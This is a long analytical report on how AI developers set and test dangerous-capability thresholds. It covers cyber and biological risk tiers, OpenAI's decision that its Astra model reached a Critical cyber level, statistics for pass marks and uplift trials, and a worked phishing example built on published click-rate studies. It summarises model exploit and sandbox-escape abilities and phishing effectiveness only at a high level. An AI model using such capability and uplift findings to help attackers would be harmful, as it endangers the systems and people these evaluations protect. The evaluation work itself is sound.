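Magic's threshold includes a tenfold reduction in the cost for a malicious expert to discover new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. A tester would need to know the cost without the model, but Magic does not specify which tools the expert is assumed to have already. If the work costs $100,000 with ordinary tools and the new model reduces that to $10,000, the model reaches the threshold. But if the expert already uses last year's AI model and spends only $30,000, the same new model cuts the cost threefold and does not reach the threshold.

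Meta's figure describes the difficulty of the vulnerabilities, which must be ones that would take teams of human experts "one month or more, on average, to find". This sensibly excludes trivial flaws, but it is awkward to apply to a flaw that a model has just discovered, because no team has spent a month looking for it. The tester would have to ask experts for an estimate or use older flaws whose search time was recorded, and a model might already know about those flaws from its training data.

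The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, proposed a figure that was easier to measure. A model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, which a tester could check by timing operators on the same tasks with and without the model. OpenAI later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues report that the reason is unknown. One possible objection is that any good programming assistant might double an operator's speed without enabling a serious attack. In terms of Gekker and colleagues' distinction, the figure was easy to measure but corresponded poorly to the threat.

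Other figures quantify the harm itself. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one with over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The economic figures in the two documents differ by a factor of more than a hundred, yet the top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is almost word for word the Critical threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, and Tier 2 closely follows the High threshold.

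OpenAI explains that the two documents serve different purposes and may use different definitions. But if OpenAI had derived each threshold from the harm it was meant to prevent, a hundredfold change in the harm would probably have changed the threshold. An engineer who found the same requirement under two such different needs would ask for the reasoning that connects it to either one.

### How OpenAI applied its Critical threshold

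In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule this out (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new controls. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

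The published evidence was strong. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this version than OpenAI's previous model, and it also discovered and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

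The threshold requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. OpenAI describes successes against a browser and an operating system but doesn't state how many systems would be enough. The conclusion rests on OpenAI's judgement of the evidence as a whole. This follows its stated process, which is to run tests with performance levels set beforehand, treat meeting those levels as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold, and then make a "holistic judgment".

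A vague threshold can still lead to a decision. It is easiest to apply when a model does well on nearly everything, as Astra did. The meaning of "many" would matter more for a model that could break into one hardened system but failed on three others. OpenAI had placed the previous model at High, and an outsider can't tell from the threshold's wording how much better that model needed to be to reach Critical.

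OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases makes up for some of this. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. If it applies this rule consistently, a vague threshold leads to extra caution. But "cannot rule out" also needs a criterion, and the framework gives no figure for how much unsuccessful searching is enough to rule an ability out.

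### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the entire frameworks of twelve developers, of which the thresholds are only one part, against 65 weighted criteria. It adapts the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion.

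Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a developer would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |
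| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk modelling, which shows how a risk turns into a harm, is one of three components of risk identification, along with classifying known risks and searching for unknown ones. The domain assumptions of a threat model therefore belong under risk identification. This part has the lowest median score of the four, and most developers scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. In governance, a developer could improve a great deal by copying its competitors, but in risk analysis even the best examples cover well under half of what Stelling and colleagues want.

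The criteria used to score developers call for a chain of reasoning much like traceability. A developer should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a measurable level of protection that must be in place if a model reaches that score. It should use risk modelling to explain why each pair keeps the remaining risk within the stated limit. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining the limit. Without a stated limit, a reader can check whether a developer kept its promise but can't tell whether the promise was strict enough.

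The gaps that the assessment found are more informative than the exact percentages. Stelling and colleagues note that they checked for the presence of commitments and not their quality, that scoring involves subjective judgement, and that a document may not reflect what a company does. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the assessment. A developer that manages risk well by another method could score poorly. Some of the documents are also out of date, since Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026.

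### Legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess the thresholds they use to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers choose the thresholds themselves and may use several tiers.

The Act requires less of developers than Jackson and colleagues say. They describe it as obliging developers to specify measurable thresholds that automatically trigger protective measures. Anthropic's reading, that the Act leaves developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures, is closer to the text.

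The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is stricter about the form of thresholds. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what models can do, but they may use other criteria for risks that tiers don't suit. METR (2025) has published a template based mainly on the Code, with a section for risk tiers.

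OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both sets of rules, and calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds". None of the three tiers contains a number. A requirement can be measurable without one if everyone agrees on what to observe, such as whether an exploit works. Tier 2's "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" is harder to defend as measurable in this way, though it at least specifies an actor, which the High threshold does not.

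The law may even encourage developers to write vague thresholds. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A promise to act when a model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts gives a prosecutor something definite to check, which a promise to act on "meaningful uplift" does not, so a developer that cared only about avoiding fines would prefer the vaguer promise.

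### The case for general wording

Developers have better reasons than the risk of fines for leaving detail out of their capability thresholds. Anthropic has explained its reasons most fully, because it started with more specific rules and later dropped some of them.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, specified particular tests. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that its models were far enough from each threshold. Its stated reasons in the changelog were that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic also dropped some specific instructions, such as using 1 percent of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities, because new research could make them obsolete.

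After the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported two cases in which it thought following the letter of the policy would have led to worse testing. In one, it replaced an evaluation's placeholder tasks with tasks it thought better, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. In the other, it finished a round of evaluations three days late, and the extra time produced better results.

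By 2026 Anthropic was saying that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is under control, but admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

Precise thresholds could also be misused. A developer that knows the exact threshold might stop looking for better ways to draw out a model's abilities once the model scores safely below it. An attacker might learn which step of an attack is hardest and which models can do it. Anthropic already removes information from the public versions of its risk reports if someone could use it to cause harm.

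General wording has also caused trouble. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which the company described in version 3.0 as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. The second is a weaker condition, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April 2026 and added an example. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a year at double the rate brings 9 × 9, or an 81-fold improvement. The example fits in one footnote, doesn't help attackers and will not go out of date. Anthropic revised the threshold again in July, explaining that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

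### A stable requirement with criteria that can change

Engineers usually handle details that may go out of date by putting them in documents beneath a stable main requirement, each with a version number and a link to the requirement above. For example, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek's verification requirements let engineers revise the report that defines an aircraft's missions without rewriting the requirement for 97.5 percent availability.

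OpenAI's Critical threshold could be the top of a similar structure. The numbers here are only for illustration.

| Level | Content | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Need | No AI model should let one attacker cause catastrophic damage through critical computer systems | Almost never |
| Requirement | OpenAI's existing condition about zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems | When the threat model changes |
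| Criteria | A dated list of ten systems that count as hardened and critical; "many" means at least four of them; a list of the tools the model may use | Perhaps once a year, and always before testing begins |
| Test | The particular software versions, tasks and number of attempts | Whenever a test leaks or becomes too easy |

This answers most of Anthropic's objections. The board would approve the requirement and perhaps the criteria, and the evaluators could replace a test without the board's approval. OpenAI's experience with ExploitBench shows why evaluators need that freedom, since the company had to build a fresh set of tasks before it could trust a perfect score. The developer could also keep the lower levels confidential and give a dated copy to a regulator or an outside evaluator. An attacker would learn nothing from that, and the recipient could later confirm that the developer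 hadn't changed the pass mark after seeing the results.

It does less to address the worry about gaming, because the developer still knows the pass mark. Vague wording isn't much protection either, because a developer that wants a low result can get one more easily by interpreting the words in its own favour. Evaluators can make gaming harder by treating a score below the mark as only one piece of evidence, as OpenAI says it does.

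OpenAI seems to have part of this structure already, since it sets performance levels for its tests in advance. But its frameworks don't contain those levels for cyber, so a reader can't trace the word "many" to a criterion. Anthropic has the most useful record of changes. It lists each revision of its policy with a reason, so readers can judge whether the company has clarified a threshold or loosened it. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that without such a record, outsiders can't easily tell this from legitimate adaptation.

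AI capability thresholds differ from engineering requirements in an important way: the developer can relax them without a customer's agreement. A contractor can't do this. The Wright brothers, for example, couldn't have lowered the Army's minimum speed after a slow flight. An AI developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and approves changes to the wording. At OpenAI, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice of its internal safety group, under the oversight of a board committee. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up. Making criteria easy to revise also makes them easy to relax, and nobody in these arrangements has quite the same interest in refusing as a customer would. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers'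 safety arguments are adequate.

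## Setting pass marks and sample sizes

Gekker and colleagues' 10 percent threshold is more precise than most developers', but a tester still has to decide how many attempts to make and how to interpret the result. A model whose true rate is exactly 10 percent would pass by chance 39 percent of the time with 20 attempts, the number each of the two imagined teams made.

### Quantity, tolerance and confidence

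When results vary by chance, a success criterion needs a quantity, a tolerance and a confidence level. The quantity is what the tester measures and the level that matters, here a success rate of 10 percent. The tolerance is the range within which a wrong verdict does little harm. A tester might decide that a 10 percent rate is dangerous, that a 5 percent rate is harmless, and that either verdict is acceptable in between. The confidence level is how reliably the test has to catch a dangerous model. At 95 percent confidence, a model at the threshold would pass at most one time in 20. (An inspector checking the markings on a drawing needs none of this, because the markings will be the same at the next look.)

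The tester can make two errors: passing a dangerous model or stopping a harmless one. The table shows how often each happens under three plans.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of passing a model whose true rate is 10% | Chance of stopping a model whose true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | At most 1 | 39% | 26% |
| 20 | None | 12% | 64% |
| 300 | At most 21 | About 5% | About 5% |

With 20 attempts, a stricter pass mark catches the dangerous model more often, but it also stops the harmless one nearly two times in three. Only more attempts can reduce both the chance of missing the dangerous model and the chance of stopping the harmless one.

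The right balance depends on what happens after a failed test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may send more models for fuller assessment than necessary, since missing a harmful ability is worse than running extra tests. That makes sense if a false alarm adds a few weeks of work. If a false alarm would keep a useful model off the market, the developer has more reason to run 300 attempts.

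The tester should fix the pass mark before seeing any results. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute says its long-term aim is to attach a set of evaluations to each capability threshold and define in advance which results would count as exceeding it.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Sometimes a model fails every attempt. If its true success rate is p, it fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and it fails n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more at 95 percent confidence, the tester needs enough attempts to make an unbroken run of failures unlikely at that rate:

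(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 5 percent, this gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 attempts.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answers from about 20 attempts upwards. To allow one success and still rule out a 5 percent success rate, the tester needs 93 attempts and has to choose that plan at the start. Running 59 attempts, seeing a success and then adding 34 more would make the test more lenient than either plan.

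Small human studies can also produce a run of failures. In a trial of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave ten biologists with PhDs up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. Graders judged none of the plans both credible and substantially improved by the model, though even one such plan could have counted as a notable result. If the ten plans were independent attempts, zero successes alone can't rule out a success rate as high as 26 percent among similar people. The graders also found technical gaps in even the best plans, which is useful evidence that a simple count leaves out.

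Even a 1 percent success rate gives an attacker a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, so the threshold has to account for how many tries the harm statement allows.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a tester makes 60 attempts by running six tasks ten times each. If a model that fails a task once will nearly always fail it again, the repeats add little information. Survey statisticians use an approximate correction for this:

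effective attempts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures how similar the results are within a task, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for identical ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 60 attempts are equivalent to about 11 independent attempts and can only rule out rates above roughly 24 percent. With ρ at 1, they are equivalent to six, and the limit rises to 39 percent. Sixty different tasks would be much more informative than six repeated tasks, but would cost more to build.

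A large set of tasks can still be unrepresentative. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that a score on a standard set of questions predicts performance on other questions in it, but real tasks don't come from that set. UK AISI found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area isn't enough to judge how much a model would help in the others.

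Attackers also choose their targets. If a model can always break into 2 percent of company networks and never into the rest, a tester who tries 59 networks at random has a 30 percent chance of seeing no successes. An attacker could scan thousands of companies for the vulnerable ones. If the harm statement allows the attacker to choose, the tester should look for the easiest realistic targets instead of taking an average.

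### How many people an uplift trial needs

A trial of uplift compares two groups, so chance affects both sides of the comparison. Suppose 10 percent of people complete a harmful task with ordinary tools, and the developer wants to know whether a model raises this to 20 percent. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

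The two success rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, counting differences in either direction (a two-sided test). The 0.842 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80 percent power). With rates of 0.10 and 0.20, the numerator is (0.990 + 0.421)², or 1.99, and the denominator is 0.01, so the trial needs 199 people per group.

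| Rise in success rate | Chance of a false alarm | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 5% | 80% | 199 |
| 10% to 20% | 5% | 95% | 329 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.5% | 80% | 338 |
| 10% to 30% | 5% | 80% | 62 |
| 10% to 50% | 5% | 80% | 20 |

Eighty percent power is a common choice in research, but here it means a one in five chance of missing a model that doubles attackers' success. A developer who worries more about missed dangers than false alarms should choose higher power.

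*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent for novel causal claims. This is reasonable for a researcher announcing a discovery but can be risky in a safety test. With 199 people per group, the stricter rate would reduce power from 80 to about 50 percent, so the trial would miss a doubling about half the time.

Trials published in 2025 and 2026 have been far smaller than 199 per group. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists an Anthropic trial with groups of 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It lists no trials by six other developers. With groups of ten and a yes-or-no outcome, only a very large effect would be statistically significant. If one person in the control group succeeded, at least seven in the other group would have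 to succeed for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided Fisher's exact test.

A more detailed outcome measure helps when samples are small. In another trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists to write a laboratory protocol and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Six people had only the internet, ten had an older model and twelve had the new one. The group with the new model averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than the internet-only group.

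Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. That mark is clear, and the result of 4.3 was far above it. But an average of 2.0 would have been hard to interpret, because the mark had no tolerance or confidence level. An average can also hide the most dangerous participant's result. The best protocol had two critical failures, and a real attacker might resemble the person who wrote it more than the average participant.

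Giving each participant many tasks is another way to learn more from a small sample. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had ten people without science backgrounds alternate between working with and without models. Another 47 people with science and programming backgrounds worked in only one condition. Across the study, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is strong evidence of uplift on computer-based tasks. But the first group's many answers came from only ten people, so they are less informative about how much uplift varies from person to person.

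Laboratory work takes longer and is harder to study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations, acknowledges that practical limits may force evaluators to use smaller samples than they need. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the usual rules about statistical power matter less in a descriptive study, which aims to observe how people use AI, although a larger study is still more likely to capture important behaviour. A developer can use such a study to decide what to test next, but can't treat the lack of a clear difference as a pass.

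The largest public laboratory trial shows how planning can go wrong even with more participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) divided 153 novices into two groups: 76 had the internet, and 77 had both the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the group with models to complete the core tasks. With that difference, about 75 people per group would have given a one-sided test 90 percent power.

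In the trial, 5.2 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds. A developer who wants to show that uplift is small should compare the upper end of the interval with the threshold. Here the upper end was 2.62, so the trial did not show that the models fell short of doubling the success rate.

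The trial was more informative about partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people with models than without reached the step. Planning to measure such steps may be cheaper than recruiting hundreds more people, provided the threat model explains why reaching them matters.

The cell culture task also shows why testers should choose the analysis in advance. Among all participants, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed significance at the 5 percent level. Among those who attended regularly, the difference was significant. The researchers had chosen the analysis of all participants as their main one before they knew who was in which group, but someone choosing afterwards could have picked either conclusion. They did lower the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the experiment,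 because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They did so before seeing which group each result came from, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour one group.

Developers also rely on expert ratings, which can involve even fewer people. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described ratings from three chemistry experts. Two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the other gave it a score of zero. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably hadn't reached the higher of the company's chemical and biological thresholds, but criticised the reliance on so few experts.

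### Turning scores into a capability level

Gekker and colleagues worked at Pattern Labs, which is now called Irregular. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a way to reduce many test results to one capability level. Testers group tasks by difficulty, run each task several times and calculate each group's success rate, which usually falls as the tasks get harder. They choose a success rate in advance, such as 10 percent, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its results cross that rate.

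Suppose testers make 25 attempts at each of five levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Successes in 25 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 80% |
| 3 | 9 | 36% |
| 4 | 3 | 12% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

If the preset rate is 10 percent, the hardest level at which the model qualifies is level 4. If the rate is 50 percent, the hardest level for the same model is level 2. Two developers who report "level 4" using different preset rates are therefore describing different abilities.

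Chance can also change the level a model is assigned. With one fewer success at difficulty 4, the measured rate would be 8 percent and the model would drop to level 3. At difficulty 5, 25 failures without a success are too few to rule out a true success rate of 10 percent at 95 percent confidence, which would take 29. The testers should report "level 4, possibly 5", or make more attempts near the crossing point.

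The preset rate should come from the threat model. At a success rate of 10 percent, an attacker who can try ten times without consequences has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so a preset rate of 10 percent may be too lenient. If the first failure would alert the defenders and end the attack, a higher rate might be reasonable. Irregular adds that attackers can often carry out a threat with different combinations of abilities, and that a model poses the risk if it meets the minimum levels for any one combination, so changing the preset rate for a single ability could change the verdict on the whole threat.

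### Separating acceptable risk from the evidence for it

ISO standard 21448 for cars separates the level of risk that car makers will accept from the amount of testing needed to support a claim about it. The standard covers dangers that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. ISO (2022) defines an acceptance criterion as a criterion "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", such as one accident per so many kilometres, based on traffic statistics. This differs from the use of the term to mean the pass mark of a test.

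*Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) describes a validation target as the amount of testing, in hours or representative miles, needed to ensure that the system meets the acceptance criteria.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation for automatic emergency braking. The feared behaviour is braking for no reason, which might cause a rear-end collision. The figures below are invented, but the steps follow the paper's.

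1. **Benchmark.** A country's vehicles travel 100 billion kilometres a year and have 50,000 rear-end collisions, or one per 2 million kilometres. The braking system must not brake without reason more often than that.
2. **Acceptance criterion.** The maker applies a safety factor of 2, so the limit becomes one unwanted braking per 4 million kilometres.
3. **Validation target.** If such events occur independently and at a constant rate, about 12 million kilometres without one would support the claim at 95 percent confidence. If the plan allows one event, the distance rises to about 19 million.

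The 12 million is three times 4 million for the same reason that 59 failures rule out a rate of 5 percent. The benchmark is conservative in one respect, because most unwanted braking doesn't cause a collision.

An AI developer could likewise set the acceptable level ("the model succeeds in less than 5 percent of attempts") separately from the target for evidence ("59 independent attempts without a success"). If the developer can run only 20 attempts, it should report weaker evidence about the 5 percent limit. If the two were combined into a single pass mark, the developer could do less testing without anyone noticing that the conclusion had become weaker.

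The precedent has limits. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse from the standard. Unlike road conditions, attackers look for the cases that testers missed. Choosing an acceptable level of risk is also difficult, and *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) treats the standard's approach to this choice as one of the main problems.

### Failures too rare to test for

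The required distance grows as the acceptable rate falls. Betschinske and colleagues warn that the same calculation gives impractical targets for more highly automated cars. They reviewed ways to reduce the driving and found that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace tests on real roads.

Two 1993 papers, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, showed that testing alone can't demonstrate the very low failure rates expected of the most critical software. Supporting a limit of one failure per billion hours at 95 percent confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand identical computers running in parallel would need 340 years.

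AI developers can run automated tests faster than that. Three million attempts at a short question may be affordable, and if all of them fail, the developer can rule out a success rate above one in a million for questions of that kind. But nobody could run an uplift trial on that scale, and an attacker may ask a different kind of question. For very rare failures, a developer needs more than these tests, such as safeguards that would still work if the model failed, and monitoring after release. ISO 21448 also requires monitoring in the field, which can include checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

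### Margins for abilities that testers missed

More attempts make a measured success rate more precise, but the rate will still understate what a model can do if the testers are using it badly. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of a common type of memory flaw. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

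Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities. In an early account, UK AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to get close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve. Developers therefore need a safety margin between the pass mark and the level they consider dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving room for better techniques or treating results as valid for a limited time, because people often find ways to get better performance from a model in the months after its release.

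The pass mark can include a margin for future improvements in technique. Suppose a 10 percent success rate is dangerous, and experience suggests that better techniques might double a model's score within six months. The pass mark should then be 5 percent, and the model has to fail 59 attempts in a row instead of 29. Allowing for a fourteenfold improvement, like the one with GPT-4 Turbo, would require a mark of about 0.7 percent and more than 400 attempts. Such a large margin would also stop many harmless models, so developers should base the margin on how much better techniques have raised recent scores.

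Testers can estimate part of the margin by giving the model more resources and seeing whether its score rises. On one biological design task, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. *Review of the CB risk determination* estimated that people attempting the task had two to ten times as many resources, and asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget. Anthropic had also run a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and reports from earlier attempts, and the model did better on every measure, so its score in the shorter test was not its limit.

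Testers can also overestimate a model if they refine their methods on the same tasks they use for the final score, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. A developer who does the same can try as many prompts and tools as time allows on the practice tasks, then use the best combination on the scoring tasks.

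## A worked example from a one-sentence concern to a verification matrix

Phishing means sending messages that seem to come from a trustworthy source to get someone's password, money or data. "AI could make phishing much worse" is a reasonable concern, and researchers have already tested parts of it on real people.

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release a new model with web search to the general public. The developer, the model, its results and all the thresholds are invented. Invented numbers are labeled "illustrative", and the base rates come from studies published in 2026.

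### What the bare concern permits

Three recent studies could each be taken as a test of the one-sentence concern. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human experts on 101 participants. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed AI-written messages to 180 American workers in a survey and asked what they would do.

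| Study | What the researchers counted | Personalised AI message | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Clicks in real work inboxes, after a general warning | 10.4% | Generic AI email 3.7%; generic human email 4.1%; email personalised by a human 24.2% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Clicks by participants in an experiment | 54% | Control email 12%; human experts 54% |
| Francia and colleagues | People who said they would open the link, knowing that the messages were simulated phishing | 43.0% with the most personal detail | 31.9% with the least |

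The results range from 10 to 54 percent, and AI either matches human experts or gets less than half their clicks. These results are all correct, but they differ because the one-sentence concern doesn't specify whom the attacker is writing to, what counts as success or what the AI has to beat.

Czybik and colleagues print the 10.4 percent click rate as 10.0 percent because they divide 330 clicks by the 3,310 emails they sent. For the other groups, they divide clicks by emails delivered, which here would give 330 ÷ 3,177, or 10.4 percent. A success criterion for clicks therefore has to specify its denominator.

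The comparison group matters more. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but everyone who got a personalised email had public information online, while most people who got a generic one did not. The generic AI email also went to about 300 employees with public information, and 5.6 to 7.6 percent of them clicked, depending on how much information there was. Among similar people, personalisation raised the click rate by about half. This estimate is rough because it rests on only about 20 clicks in the generic group.

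### Three versions of the harm statement

The second version fills in every field that a harm statement needs. The numbers and the date are illustrative.

> A criminal with no security training, working alone for one week with $150, uses the released model, with its web search and safeguards on, to send tailored phishing emails to the staff of an organisation that has ordinary spam filtering and yearly awareness training. The organisation loses at least twice as much money as it would if the same person instead used the search engines and free, downloadable language models available on 1 January 2026. The work of tailoring a convincing message to each employee currently holds such criminals back.

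The last sentence has some support. A senior security researcher on Czybik's team spent seven minutes on each personalised email, five on research and two on writing. The team's automated system took about 45 seconds per email, but experts had to build it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a phishing scenario at about this level of detail. An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 gets into a small company's email and changes the payment details on a genuine invoice. The paper's baseline is a criminal who gets no significant benefit from AI. The baseline in the version above includes downloadable models, because the developer wants to know what this release would add.

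The third version names one message and one company, both invented, and its numbers are illustrative too.

> When the model rewrites template 14, a notice about parking permits, at least 15 percent of Harbour Lane Insurance's 600 employees click the link.

| Version | Tests it permits | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bare concern | Almost any: a survey, a field trial, a count of complaints to the police, a set of hacking puzzles | Who attacks whom, with what help, compared with what, and how much worse is "much worse" |
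| Every field filled | A field trial against the baseline models; a trial with untrained users; a check of what the model can find out about employees; a calculation of costs | How to get from clicks to money; which organisations to recruit; how many criminals would try |
| One template, one company | One field trial, which anyone can score | Whether the result holds for another message, another company or the same staff a month later |

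Two teams would almost certainly agree on the third version, but the developer would learn very little from it because click rates depend heavily on the message. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 students under eight conditions. A threat about course registration drew clicks from 37.3 percent, compared with an average of 13.3 percent across all conditions. A developer who tested only that message would estimate the danger at nearly three times the average.

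### Splitting the middle version into measures

No tester can wait for an organisation to lose money, so the developer has to break the loss into parts:

loss = emails delivered × share of recipients who click × average loss per click

Message quality affects the share of employees who click. Targeting determines how many employees can get a tailored message, and volume concerns whether an untrained person can prepare that many messages. Cost per victim shows whether the attack fits the criminal's budget.

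For message quality, the base rate is the 10.4 percent click rate that Czybik and colleagues found, since they used small downloadable models that predate January 2026. Their human author's emails reached 24.2 percent, so a better model has room to double the base rate. The threshold has to be a ratio of the new model's click rate to that of the older models, with both sets of emails going to the same organisations in the same weeks, because a fixed click rate would mostly reflect how alert the staff were.

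Coverage is a more useful measure of targeting than accuracy because it has more room for improvement. Heiding and colleagues' tool already produced accurate profiles in 88 percent of cases, while Czybik and colleagues found public information for only 52 percent of the university's employees. The threshold also requires the detail to be correct, because mistakes give the attacker away. One of Francia and colleagues' participants became suspicious of a message about lesson plans because they had never written any. More information doesn't always help the attacker. In the field study, employees with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3 percent of personalised emails, about half the rate of the other two groups.

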